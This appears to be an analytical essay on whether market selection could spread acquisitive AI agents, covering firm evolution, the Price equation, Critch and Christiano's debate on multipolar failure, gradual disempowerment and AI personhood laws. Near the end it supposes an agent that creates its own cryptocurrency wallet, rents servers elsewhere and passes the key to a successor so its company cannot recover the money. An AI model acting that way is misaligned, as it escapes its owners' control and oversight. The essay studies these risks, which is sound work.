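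The warehouse company rents a model that its competitors can rent too. The developer sells that model as its product, and can stay ahead of other developers for a while by keeping the weights secret. Developers compete with one another and so do their customers, but the two contests can have different results. A warehouse company that adopts the best model available may still go bankrupt in a month when the developer gains ten new customers. Hendrycks's "corporations and militaries" could be competing in either contest, and evidence about one isn't evidence about the other.

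### Whether firms can reproduce

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that the comparison with biology fails because companies reproduce badly. He was answering the claim that limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure, and he asks how much pressure they produce.

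Companies compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its senior managers, and a spin-off cannot copy its parent's chief executive. If companies no longer resembled their ancestors after four generations, selection could only accumulate over four generations, because the effects of earlier selection would be lost. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it arise. He says companies would be at most ten generations into their evolution even if they had always copied themselves perfectly.

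Yudkowsky grants that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but he calls this winnowing. Stars are winnowed in the same way. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in tonight's sky, but the stars that last do not pass their longevity on to new ones. He measures what selection contributes in bits, the unit of information in one yes-or-no answer. A cull that removes half the candidates supplies one bit, so ten such culls can pick out one design from 1,024. Specifying the complex features of a company takes hundreds of bits, and he attributes nearly all of them to human intelligence.

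One reader commented on the essay that a company with a successful idea needs no offspring, because other companies are likely to copy the idea. Another reader doubted that companies reliably copy successful ideas. W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s, and few had adopted it even after 1987, when the United States created an award to encourage quality.

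A third reader pointed out that Yudkowsky lists the conditions for building complex adaptations, but a dangerous trait that already exists can spread in a single step. In the reader's example, one self-copying machine loses the circuit that should stop it, and its descendants go on multiplying after all the others have stopped. K's one-line instruction to keep money could spread just as quickly. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that firms will gradually evolve elaborate power-seeking strategies that nobody designed, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a market could spread an acquisitive agent that a developer has already built.

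The objection may also stop applying if companies no longer consist of people. The writer Gwern Branwen asked why no exceptional company has cloned itself and taken over every market, and answered that companies are made of people, who are hard to copy. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) replies that AI workers are easy to copy. A firm staffed entirely by AI could copy a successful team, with its skills and ways of working intact, and put it to work on a thousand projects. Somebody could also start a hundred companies and have a copy of an AI system as capable as Elon Musk run each one. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

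If he is right, companies would gain the heredity that Yudkowsky finds missing, but they would still need variation, which exact copying tends to remove. Yudkowsky endorses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanomachines so that any error scrambles them, because machines that copy themselves exactly will not evolve. Customers would have no reason to choose one of a hundred identical companies over another until somebody changed one or the companies learned different things from their work.

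Selection also depends on who owns the copies. A company that opens a hundred identical branches has grown rather than reproduced, and its head office decides which branches to keep. Patel imagines such a firm giving more capital and computing power to departments with better results, which would be selection by the firm. He thinks the firm would still need outside profits and losses to correct its internal plans. Full automation could therefore shift a good deal of selection from markets to head offices.

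But Patel also predicts that automated firms will differ mainly in their private models and data. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it, without stealing them. If competitors can't copy a model, the difference between firms lasts longer, and selection among firms has more time to act on it.

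### How strongly markets favour better firms

All of this assumes that better firms grow at the expense of worse ones. Economists have measured how much this happens, and their results depend partly on how they define "better".

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on producers' prices and quantities. More efficient producers tended to charge less, so measuring productivity by revenue hid part of their advantage. For example, if one concrete plant made 1,100 tonnes per worker and sold it at 90 dollars a tonne, and another made 900 tonnes per worker and sold it at 110, each would bring in 99,000 dollars per worker. They would look equally productive, although the first made more concrete per worker. According to Foster and colleagues, earlier studies had mixed up efficiency and demand and so understated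 how much each affects a producer's survival. A market may therefore select firms quite strongly without selecting them for efficiency. An AI agent that reduces waste can raise revenue by the same amount as one that persuades customers to pay more.

Among surviving firms, however, the better performers do not seem to grow much faster than the rest. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) concludes that selection is "much less strong than usually assumed". The study followed Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees, and compared firms within the same narrow industry. These firms differed enough for selection to act on. In 2004, a French firm near the top of its industry produced between 2.5 and 13 times as much value per worker as one near the bottom, depending on the industry.

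More productive firms grew faster in nearly every industry, but only slightly. Bottazzi and colleagues found that productivity typically accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in sales growth, and most often less than 3 per cent. Profit margins accounted for about 5 per cent. Their measure of productivity's contribution averages about 0.12 across industries, which they read as a share of the variation their model explains. Reading it as a share of all the variation, which its formula seems to allow, would raise productivity's contribution to about 12 per cent and still leave most of the variation unexplained. The link did not become stronger when they averaged over four or five years to give slow effects time to appear, and in about half the industries it was then too weak to distinguish from zero.

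Productive firms were clearly more profitable, but profitable firms hardly grew faster than others. An owner may pay out the profits instead of expanding, and then the firm adds no copies of its agent, however much the agent earns.

The same researchers also split each industry's productivity gain into three parts: improvement inside firms, the shift of business towards firms that were already more productive, and an interaction between the two, which is positive if the firms that improve also gain business.

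| Share of productivity growth, weighting firms by sales | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement inside firms | 152.7% | 89.2% |
| Shift towards already productive firms | −29.7% | 11.8% |
| Interaction | −23.0% | −1.0% |

In Italy, business shifted on average towards less productive firms, but improvement inside firms more than offset this. Weighting firms by employment makes the shift positive in both countries, at 41 per cent in Italy and 63 per cent in France, but also makes the interaction strongly negative. The estimate of selection among firms therefore depends heavily on the method, but improvement inside firms is large by either method. If AI follows the same pattern, managers' decisions about what to adopt will change an industry's AI systems more than the growth and decline of firms will.

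These figures are a limited guide to AI. The researchers could not measure how much firms entering and leaving the market contributed, and they cite evidence that around half of new firms close within five years, so closures may select among firms more strongly than growth does. Some firms become more productive by cutting staff and shrinking, which looks like weak selection but may be restructuring. The data also come from factories and predate modern AI. A software company can take on new customers without building anything, so its growth may follow its success more closely.

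A firm's success may do little to spread its AI agents' traits. Suppose that differences between purchasing agents explained a fifth of the differences in productivity (an invented and generous figure) and that agents affected growth only through productivity. If productivity explains 5 per cent of the variation in growth, the agents would explain 1 per cent.

### The Price equation for agents inside firms

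Price's equation, which measured K's rise in the invented trial, has a version for agents that belong to different firms. Harré uses it for economic organisations. When copies are exact and the firms start with equal numbers of agents, it reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

As before, z is 1 for K and 0 for R, and w is the number of copies an agent leaves. W is the average number of copies left by a firm's agents, and Z is the share of those agents that are K. The between-firm term, Cov(W, Z), is positive if agents multiply faster at firms with a larger share of K. The within-firm term is the covariance of w and z inside each firm, averaged over the firms, with E denoting the average. It is positive if K agents multiply faster than R agents at the same firm.

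Suppose two more companies, X and Y, have 100 purchasing agents each. Over a year, copies of K increase by 50% in X and fall by 20% in Y, while copies of R increase by 80% in X and stay level in Y.

| | K before | R before | K after | R after | K's share before | K's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 80 | 20 | 120 | 36 | 80% | 76.9% |
| Firm Y | 20 | 80 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 16.7% |
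| Both | 100 | 100 | 136 | 116 | 50% | 54.0% |

K loses share inside both firms and gains share overall. This happens because X, where most of the K agents work, grew by 56 per cent while Y shrank by 4 per cent. On average, an agent left 1.56 copies in X, 0.96 in Y and 1.26 across both. The between-firm term is therefore

Cov(W, Z) = ½ [(1.56 − 1.26)(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.96 − 1.26)(0.2 − 0.5)] = 0.09

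Inside a firm, the covariance is the share of K times the share of R times the difference between their multipliers:

X: 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.5 − 1.8) = −0.048

Y: 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.032

These average −0.04. Dividing both terms by 1.26 gives +7.1 percentage points between firms and −3.2 within them, which add up to the rise from 50 to 54 per cent.

The within-firm term measures selection by firms. Finance departments in both companies like getting money back, so they favour R when they add agents, and Y cuts only K agents. K agents therefore did worse than R agents in both companies. K still gained across the industry because the firm with more K agents grew, even as its managers were moving away from them. An analyst who counted agents across the industry might report that agents that keep money are outcompeting agents that return it. People often make this mistake about AI, reading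 a trait's spread across an industry as the success of the AI systems that have it.

K's gain would not last, either. If the same multipliers applied every year, K's share would reach nearly 59 per cent after three years, then decline and fall below half in the eighth year, because R would keep gaining share within X. K could keep its lead only if new firms kept starting with X's original mixture of agents, or if X's managers changed their preference. Growth among firms can outweigh an opposing preference inside them for a time, but only faithful copying of whole firms could make the effect permanent, so Yudkowsky's doubt about whether companies can pass on their character matters here too.

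### Growth that the agents did not cause

The calculation doesn't show why X grew. X might have expanded because K bought supplies cheaply, or because X had won a ten-year contract with a hospital chain. The between-firm term is 7.1 points in both cases. Harré chose the equation partly because it consists only of covariances and needs no assumptions about causes.

How much K spreads can depend heavily on luck. Suppose the contract alone determined which company grew, and it went to Y instead of X. Y's multipliers are then 1.5 for K and 1.8 for R, and X's are 0.8 and 1.0. Y's 20 K agents become 30 and its 80 R agents become 144, while X ends with 64 K agents and 20 R agents. K's share of the industry falls from 50 to 36 per cent, and the between-firm term changes from +7.1 to −10.5 points. K behaves the same way as before, but it now declines instead of spreading because of a contract that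 had nothing to do with purchasing.

The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such effects cross-level by-products. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), he points out that selection at one level can cause a trait to be associated with success at another. In the contract example, the agents spread because their firm succeeds. The effect can also run upwards, from agents to firms. Suppose every K agent leaves 1.5 copies and every R agent leaves one, whichever firm it works for. X then grows by 40 per cent and Y by 10 per cent, because X started with more K agents. K's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the equation assigns 3.6 of those 10 points to the between-firm term, even though no agent did better or worse for belonging to one firm rather than the other.

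An experiment could separate these possibilities. If researchers randomly chose which of X's and Y's warehouses used K, the contract would no longer be correlated with using K, and any remaining difference in the warehouses' growth would be evidence about K. Without an experiment, researchers could compare similar firms that adopted K at different times. Harré also offers a longer version of the equation that separates selection among a firm's human workers from selection among its AI agents and adds terms for the interaction between them. This version would help locate a change within a firm, but its terms are also covariances, so they can't identify the cause of the change.

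Even if we could prove that K caused X's growth, we still wouldn't know which trait that growth favoured. Cheap purchases benefit X and create work for all its agents, and the R agents in X multiplied faster than the K agents. Biologists see a similar pattern when a trait helps a group but the individuals that carry it become a smaller share of that group. Whether K's reserve also brought AI closer to power depends on who controlled the money.

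### When rivalry changes a company's rules

Competition can also change how a company behaves before any customer leaves. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

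In Nelson and Winter's terms, Anthropic replaced a routine, and the new one makes its conduct depend on how close its competitors are. This supports Hendrycks's view that rivalry limits how cautious a developer can be. But it isn't an example of selection among firms, since no firm had to close or lose market share for the change to happen. Managers who expect a cautious company to fall behind can change its rules beforehand, and may do so even if they overestimate that risk. The Italian and French figures suggest that such overestimates are possible, although delay may hurt a company more in a race between a few AI developers than in ordinary manufacturing.

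The new rule applies to the company, not to Claude. A company may relax its pause policy while training its models to be less acquisitive, or keep a strict policy and accidentally train an acquisitive model. The policy can still affect the models indirectly, because a developer that is less willing to stop may have less time to find and remove a bad disposition. Showing that this had happened would require evidence about the models themselves.

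### Humans and AI as a single unit

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have suggested that people and AI systems could eventually succeed or fail together, as one evolutionary individual. They compare this possibility to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement of their paper, describes the idea as "still speculative". It lists as early signs AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

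*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) applies the idea to companies. Rainey writes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this if a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision structures were all stored in a system that somebody could copy elsewhere. The copy would recruit new people, and the resulting organisation would resemble its parent. Competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced similar descendants, and those businesses would probably keep the employees who complied with the AI system's routines. Rainey's firms still have people in them when they reproduce, unlike Patel's, which can reproduce because they have replaced their people.

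An obvious objection is that AI has so far been a product or a tool. A company can replace its supplier's model over a weekend and remain the same company, and whether its employees have children doesn't depend on which model it uses. Rainey anticipates part of this objection, warning that a transition of this kind could be hard to recognise because the new component first appears as a tool. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria, and Rainey says that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts such a merger will end up controlling it.

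He is right that being a tool today does not rule out a larger role later, but his own test requires more than dependence. The combination of human and AI must itself have offspring that inherit its traits. He says that current large language models broadly fit a different description, as systems that persist and change through retraining without reproducing independently. He suggests that people and AI could pass the test if, for example, institutions gave every child an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. Among businesses, the nearest equivalent would be a company that sold complete copies of its AI-run organisation to new owners, who then hired staff to fit it and later sold copies of their own.

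## Trace who owns and controls the proceeds

If a company did sell copies of its AI-run organisation, it would receive the buyers' money and its shareholders could spend it. Someone might still describe the sale as resources flowing to AI. That phrase can mean that AI systems run on the resources, decide how to use them, or own them, and any one of these can be true without the others.

In the invented company, agent K runs on a data-centre firm's computers and decides how to spend the 8,000 dollars it has saved. K owns neither the computers nor the money, which is in a company account that the finance department could empty in an afternoon. K has been acquiring for its principal, the company, which owns what K gained and can redirect it or take it back. An AI system acquires for itself when it, or the lineage it belongs to, controls resources that its principal cannot readily recover. The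 two cases may look the same in a spending record, because 1,000 dollars a month goes unspent in both.

### Where 100 units of revenue go

Suppose the developer of K's model receives 100 units of revenue from its customers and spends all of it. The amounts are invented.

| Spending | Units | Who owns the money next | Who decided to spend it this way | What the money runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 20 | Employees | The developer's managers | Households |
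| Tax | 5 | The state | Legislators | Public services |
| Dividends | 5 | Shareholders | The developer's board | Whatever shareholders buy |
| Computing for current models | 40 | A data-centre firm | The developer's managers | Copies of the model at work for customers |
| Training of successors | 30 | Suppliers of computing and data | The developer's managers | Training runs |

The 40 units spent on computing go to a data-centre firm, which pays its staff, electricity supplier, chip maker and shareholders. The 30 units spent on training also go to other parties, but they leave the developer with a lasting asset, the weights of the next model.

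AI systems use 70 of the 100 units but own none of them, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to count those units as AI's income. A haulage firm that spends 70 per cent of its revenue on lorries and diesel puts more lorries on the road, but the lorries don't earn anything. The money spent on training does extend the model's lineage, as copying K extended K's. That is a reason to expect more such models, but it isn't evidence of who is getting richer.

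Control can change while ownership stays the same. If the managers let an agent choose which data centre to rent, the agent decides where 40 units go, but the money still belongs to the developer until it pays the bill. The managers can take the decision back next month. If, after ten years, nobody left at the developer understands the contracts well enough to choose, the managers would still have the legal right to overrule the agent but might not be able to use that right sensibly.

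### The sums in 2026

In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned as much as 725 billion dollars in capital spending for the year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By November the total looked likely to reach 740 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at 207 billion dollars, up from 113 billion a year earlier. Most of the third-quarter spending went on chips and server sites.

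This spending increases AI activity because more machines can run more copies of more models. The four companies own the machines, and their payments went to chipmakers, builders and power suppliers. If Alphabet used a new data centre to store videos instead, no AI system would have a claim against the company. The owners also receive the revenue from the machines. Amazon's cloud division took in 46 billion dollars in the third quarter, up 39 per cent. The same figures show that Amazon spent a record 75.8 billion dollars on capital.

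The amount the companies pay out has changed. In the first nine months of 2026 the four spent 496.7 billion dollars on data centres and other fixed assets, nearly all of the 498 billion in cash that their operations generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish finance site. In the same months of 2025 they spent about 64 per cent of their operating cash. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares, after spending more than 66 billion dollars on buybacks a year earlier. A buyback pays cash to shareholders, so in the ledger this money has moved from the dividends row to the computing rows.

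Shareholders still own the companies, and they reacted to the third-quarter results, after which Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent. Lenders also have a growing claim on whatever the data centres earn. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the four companies and Oracle issued 218 billion dollars of bonds in the first nine months of the year, and Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach 1,163 billion dollars in 2027. All these claims belong to people and institutions, so the accounts will not show that AI systems are gaining power from the boom. Evidence for that would have to come from looking at who makes the decisions.

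### Why firms that pay out less may outlast the others

Managers chose to reinvest, and they might choose differently next year. But competition could also favour firms that reinvest, whatever their managers think. In 1953 Milton Friedman used an argument like Alchian's to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model in which the firms that maximise profit are the ones sure to fail.

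A firm in their model starts with liquid capital y. By time t it has earned X(t) in total, and the entrepreneur who runs it has withdrawn W(t) for himself and the investors. Its capital is then

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

and it fails as soon as Y reaches zero. Earnings fluctuate at random around a trend. At every moment, the entrepreneur picks an average rate of earnings, m, and a variance, s, from the combinations available at the firm's current level of capital. Profit is the expected value of all withdrawals up to the time of failure, T, discounted at the market interest rate r:

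E ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dW(t)

Dutta and Radner count withdrawals rather than earnings because an entrepreneur who maximised discounted earnings would never pay anything out, so the investors would never see a return.

They make four assumptions:

- At each level of capital, the set of available combinations of m and s is compact (it is bounded and includes its own limits), and at least one combination with positive average earnings is available at every level.
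- Every available combination involves some risk, so s is always above zero.
- Returns decrease with size. An extra amount ε of capital raises the highest available average earnings by less than rε, and that highest average is positive.
- The greatest achievable profit, as a function of starting capital, is twice continuously differentiable. This must hold when the entrepreneur can withdraw money as fast as he likes, and also for a sequence of limits on the speed of withdrawal that rises to infinity.

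They prove that, under these assumptions, the most profitable withdrawal policy has a fixed barrier, b*. The entrepreneur withdraws nothing while capital is below b* and immediately withdraws any excess above it. He always takes the highest average earnings available for the risk he accepts. With almost no capital left he maximises the ratio of m to s, and at the barrier he maximises m. Because the firm's reserves never exceed b*, a run of losses eventually uses them up. Its expected time to failure is finite however much capital it starts with, so it fails with probability one.

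Other policies give a firm some chance of lasting forever. In the simplest case m and s are fixed and the firm pays out a constant amount w a year, less than m. Its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

For example, a firm might start with 50 units and have annual earnings that average 10, with a variance of 400. If it pays out 9 units a year, it has a 22 per cent chance of surviving forever. Paying out 5 raises the chance to 71 per cent, and paying out nothing raises it to 92 per cent.

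Dutta and Radner show that investors may still finance such firms, provided either that the firms' potential returns are spread out, so that only a negligible share of firms can offer the very highest, or that starting a firm involves no unrecoverable cost. The market return is then lower than the best firms could pay, so an entrepreneur with an unusually good business can pay investors that return and leave the surplus in the firm. In their example of a surviving firm, investors receive the market return and the entrepreneur at first takes nothing for himself. If a similar group of new firms enters each year, and each group includes on average some firms that will last forever, the ratio of profit-maximisers still in business to these permanent survivors tends to zero.

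In the long run, the owners of surviving firms may therefore be the people who withdrew the least money from them. That goes a little beyond the theorem, which doesn't rank owners by how much they consume. The model contains no AI systems, so a change in an AI system's aims can't explain the result. If firms like these ran on AI, an observer would see more and more wealth going into machines and might conclude that the machines had become greedy. K's habit of holding money back could spread in the same way, as part of a firm that survived because it kept cash in reserve.

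The model has several limits. A finite expected lifetime can still be centuries long. Shareholders may replace an entrepreneur who hoards assets, or another firm may take over the company. Dutta and Radner say this threat could restrain hoarding but not necessarily end it. Their model also leaves out competition for customers. Their early work on such competition suggested that profit-maximising firms may survive it but are not certain to. Other economists have built models in which markets do favour firms that maximise profit.

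The result also disappears if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then accept only the highest return. Even the shortest delay in copying restores the result. Patel's automated firms would come closer to instant copying, except for the models and data they kept private.

### Critch and Christiano on whether owners keep the gains

Owners who reinvest everything can still decide to stop, but in 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which they no longer could. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from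 outside. They sell people plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that they do harm. Their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. Eventually the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the web's business. They all end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives each one. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it makes little difference who is in front.

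Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they work for want), objected in the comments. He agreed that competition would make firms produce and invest a great deal, but said we can't infer from this what anyone does with the proceeds. A firm with a well-aligned automated chief executive could join the same web and work just as efficiently, and it would hand over the gains when its shareholders asked. He asked at which step the shareholders lost out.

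Critch answered that the boards give up control one decision at a time. Meetings between a board and its automated chief executive slow the company down, so the board tells the system to stop consulting it. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Each system becomes a little less responsive to what its board wants, even though it has done what the board told it.

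Christiano didn't accept that such systems are aligned. If a system keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what she wants, or won't give her property back when she asks, it has failed in exactly the way that alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. Their underlying disagreement is about how much an owner must sacrifice in competition to remain able to redirect the proceeds. Christiano thinks the sacrifice is tiny unless alignment itself proves difficult. Critch thinks it will be large by default, because rivals who can't coordinate will push one another into giving up control.

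To show how weak the pressure might be, Christiano imagined an economy where people on average save 99 per cent of their income and one owner saves only 95 per cent. By the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, he reckoned, her share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is even smaller, at about a third:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

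Someone who saved only half of her income would keep about 1 per cent of her original share but would be about 100 times richer than when she started. Selection for saving can therefore remove almost all of a person's influence without making her poor, and a modest difference in consumption does little harm even over enormous growth. Christiano adds that taxes usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

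Critch replied that people who merely want influence will often invest in, or copy, whoever is best at accumulating it, until a culture that values nothing else dominates. Christiano asked why people who care about human welfare couldn't accumulate just as well and spend the money later, and asked for a concrete example of accumulators cooperating better than everyone else. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he didn't explain why firms that cared about people couldn't make the same agreement.

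The invented purchasing trial partly supports each position. R missed the cheap stock while waiting for approval, so oversight put it at a disadvantage, as Critch says. But K avoided the delay because it had permission to spend, even though it owned nothing and the company kept the account. The need for speed alone doesn't force an owner to give up the proceeds as long as she can act quickly through an agent and recover the money afterwards. For Critch's story to hold, recovery must also become too slow, too expensive or impossible.

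Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would allow that outcome. The leading powers already regulate companies to prevent harms much smaller than human extinction, and he thought they were few enough to bargain with one another. Critch was less confident. He saw a chance of 10 per cent or more that, this century, rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

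Receiving the proceeds may not be enough to protect an owner, though. Another commenter pointed out that raising the value of a company's shares doesn't necessarily benefit its shareholders. Someone who owns shares in a chemical company and lives downstream from its plant can receive every dividend and still be worse off.

### Ownership without influence

If Christiano's reply is right, the owners of well-aligned systems are protected. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even this may not preserve human influence. They think economies and governments have served people reasonably well because both depended on people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people's abilities and wants shape most of what the economy produces. If AI systems do most of the work, households will lose their main source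 of income, and production will depend less on what they want.

Politics might not correct this. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens satisfied than one that needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and favourable laws then bring them more money. Firms and officials who refuse to hand decisions to AI are outcompeted by those who hand them over.

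Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state benefits while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, because demand for other uses has raised the price of land, energy and raw materials.

The ledger can illustrate relative disempowerment. Suppose wages fall from 20 units to 2 while tax and dividends stay at 5 each, leaving 88 units for computing and training. Every unit still belongs to a person, a firm or a government, but employees, shareholders and the state together receive 12 units from this developer instead of 30. If most firms spent their revenue like this, people could still own everything but have little effect on what the economy was used for.

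The argument becomes less clear when Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems may "command a growing share of economic resources". An AI system doesn't control electricity just by running on it. They also say that AI systems may outcompete humans for land, but an AI system has no money of its own, so a firm would have to make the bid, and the gains would go to that firm's owners. Absolute disempowerment could then be a disaster that a few people inflict on the rest. Kulveit and colleagues do recognise a worse possibility, in which a great deal of power passes to AI systems themselves, some of which might "effectively own themselves", but that requires people to lose control as well as wages.

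*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need, and that power could end up with a few capital owners, executives and officials. But it finds little reason to think that, without misaligned AI systems, the people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too. Other critics add that people will still own the capital, know what their AI systems are doing and be able to redirect them.

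Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is fragile. Governments have seized property before. Ordinary savers may also find it hard to invest in such a fast-changing economy, since the companies that end up with the gains may not exist yet or may not sell shares to the public. And people may own assets only nominally, because an AI system manages them so profitably that the owners never intervene. Figures from a commenter on the LessWrong essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* suggest that few people live on property income even now. The commenter put the share of US income tax returns that include rent at 7 per cent and guessed that somewhat more than 1 per cent of Americans could live comfortably on rents from land.

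These replies are strong arguments against the idea that human ownership will protect most people. But seizure and bad investments move wealth from one set of owners to another, so they don't explain how all of humanity could lose. Only the third reply explains that, and like Critch's story, it assumes that owners will stop using their power to intervene and later find that they can't get it back. Kulveit and his co-authors explain well why owners might stop, but they say much less about why an aligned system would refuse an owner who wanted to start intervening again.

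*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because people who can see their influence shrinking have a reason to interrupt AI progress. OpenAI showed that a developer can do so when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, though the interruption was short.

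### Whether an AI system can own property

Owning property requires legal personhood, which states give to people and to organisations such as companies. No US state appears to extend it to AI systems, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four that have banned doing so: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, most recently, Tennessee.

Tennessee's SB 837 excludes AI from the state's definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The state senate passed it 26 to 6 and the house 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in June.

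Newer bills are more specific. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and deny them any form of legal personhood. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* has the same aims. AI Frontiers reports that the recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from certain activities, including owning property and holding corporate office. The Regulatory Review listed the Ohio and Missouri bills among those pending in June. Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March.

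Part of the motive is liability. Legislators and lawyers worry that a company could blame an AI "person" for harm that the company caused, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports. If the software cannot own anything, an injured customer can sue only the people and companies behind it.

These laws settle who owns the proceeds but not who controls them. A company can own a bank account and let an AI system decide every payment, and its directors can approve whatever the system proposes without reading it. Statutes that deny AI personhood would not prevent this. A ban on AI systems as company directors would come closer, but a company could comply by appointing a human director who always follows the system's advice.

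### When an agent holds the keys

An agent can also hold money in practice, regardless of who legally owns it. Its control then depends on who can take the money back. If the invented company gives K a payment card, the bank can cancel the card within minutes. If K has a cryptocurrency wallet instead, anyone who knows the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. If the finance department keeps a copy of the key, it can still empty the wallet at any time.

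Suppose instead that K creates the wallet itself and nobody else has the key. The company still legally owns the money, but can recover it only by getting K to send it back or, while the company controls the machine where K runs, by finding the key there. If K uses the wallet to rent a server somewhere else and moves there, the company loses the second option. K is then paying for its own computing with money that the company can't recover without K's cooperation, so it has acquired on its own account, although no law has changed. Rana and Singh's proposed ban on agents that obtain cloud computing for themselves would prohibit this arrangement.

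The firm that rents out the server could still switch it off, and a court could order that firm to hand over the contents of its disks. An exchange could refuse to turn the cryptocurrency into dollars. To understand what it means that an agent "has" a million dollars, we therefore need to know who else holds the key, who controls the machine, who can change the agent's instructions and whether the agent has passed the key to other systems. If K gave the key to a successor before the company shut K down, the money would remain with K's lineage.

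## Find out what choosing for revenue does to an AI system's dispositions

A company that ranks its agents by revenue and copies the top earners may also copy habits it isn't checking for. An agent could, for example, pass the key to its wallet to a successor, and no company would knowingly keep an agent that did this. Whether such habits get copied depends on which dispositions the highest-earning agents tend to have.

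### Correlated response

Farmers who bred dairy cows for milk yield unintentionally made them less fertile. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait changes another because the two occur together in the animals that breeders keep.

We can work out the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose a firm tries many AI models, keeps the 20 per cent that bring in the most revenue, and replaces the rest with copies of those. Revenue and acquisitiveness both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them is 0.3, and copies fully inherit their acquisitiveness. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). Three-tenths of that lead carries over to acquisitiveness, so in one round the average rises by

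0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations

If the correlation is −0.3, acquisitiveness falls by the same amount. If copies inherit only half of the difference, the change is 0.21 in either direction.

A shift of 0.42 matters most at the extremes. Before selection, about 2.3 per cent of the models are more than two standard deviations above average in acquisitiveness. After one round, the share is about 5.1 per cent with the positive correlation and 0.6 per cent with the negative one. Further rounds can add to the change as long as developers keep producing new variants.

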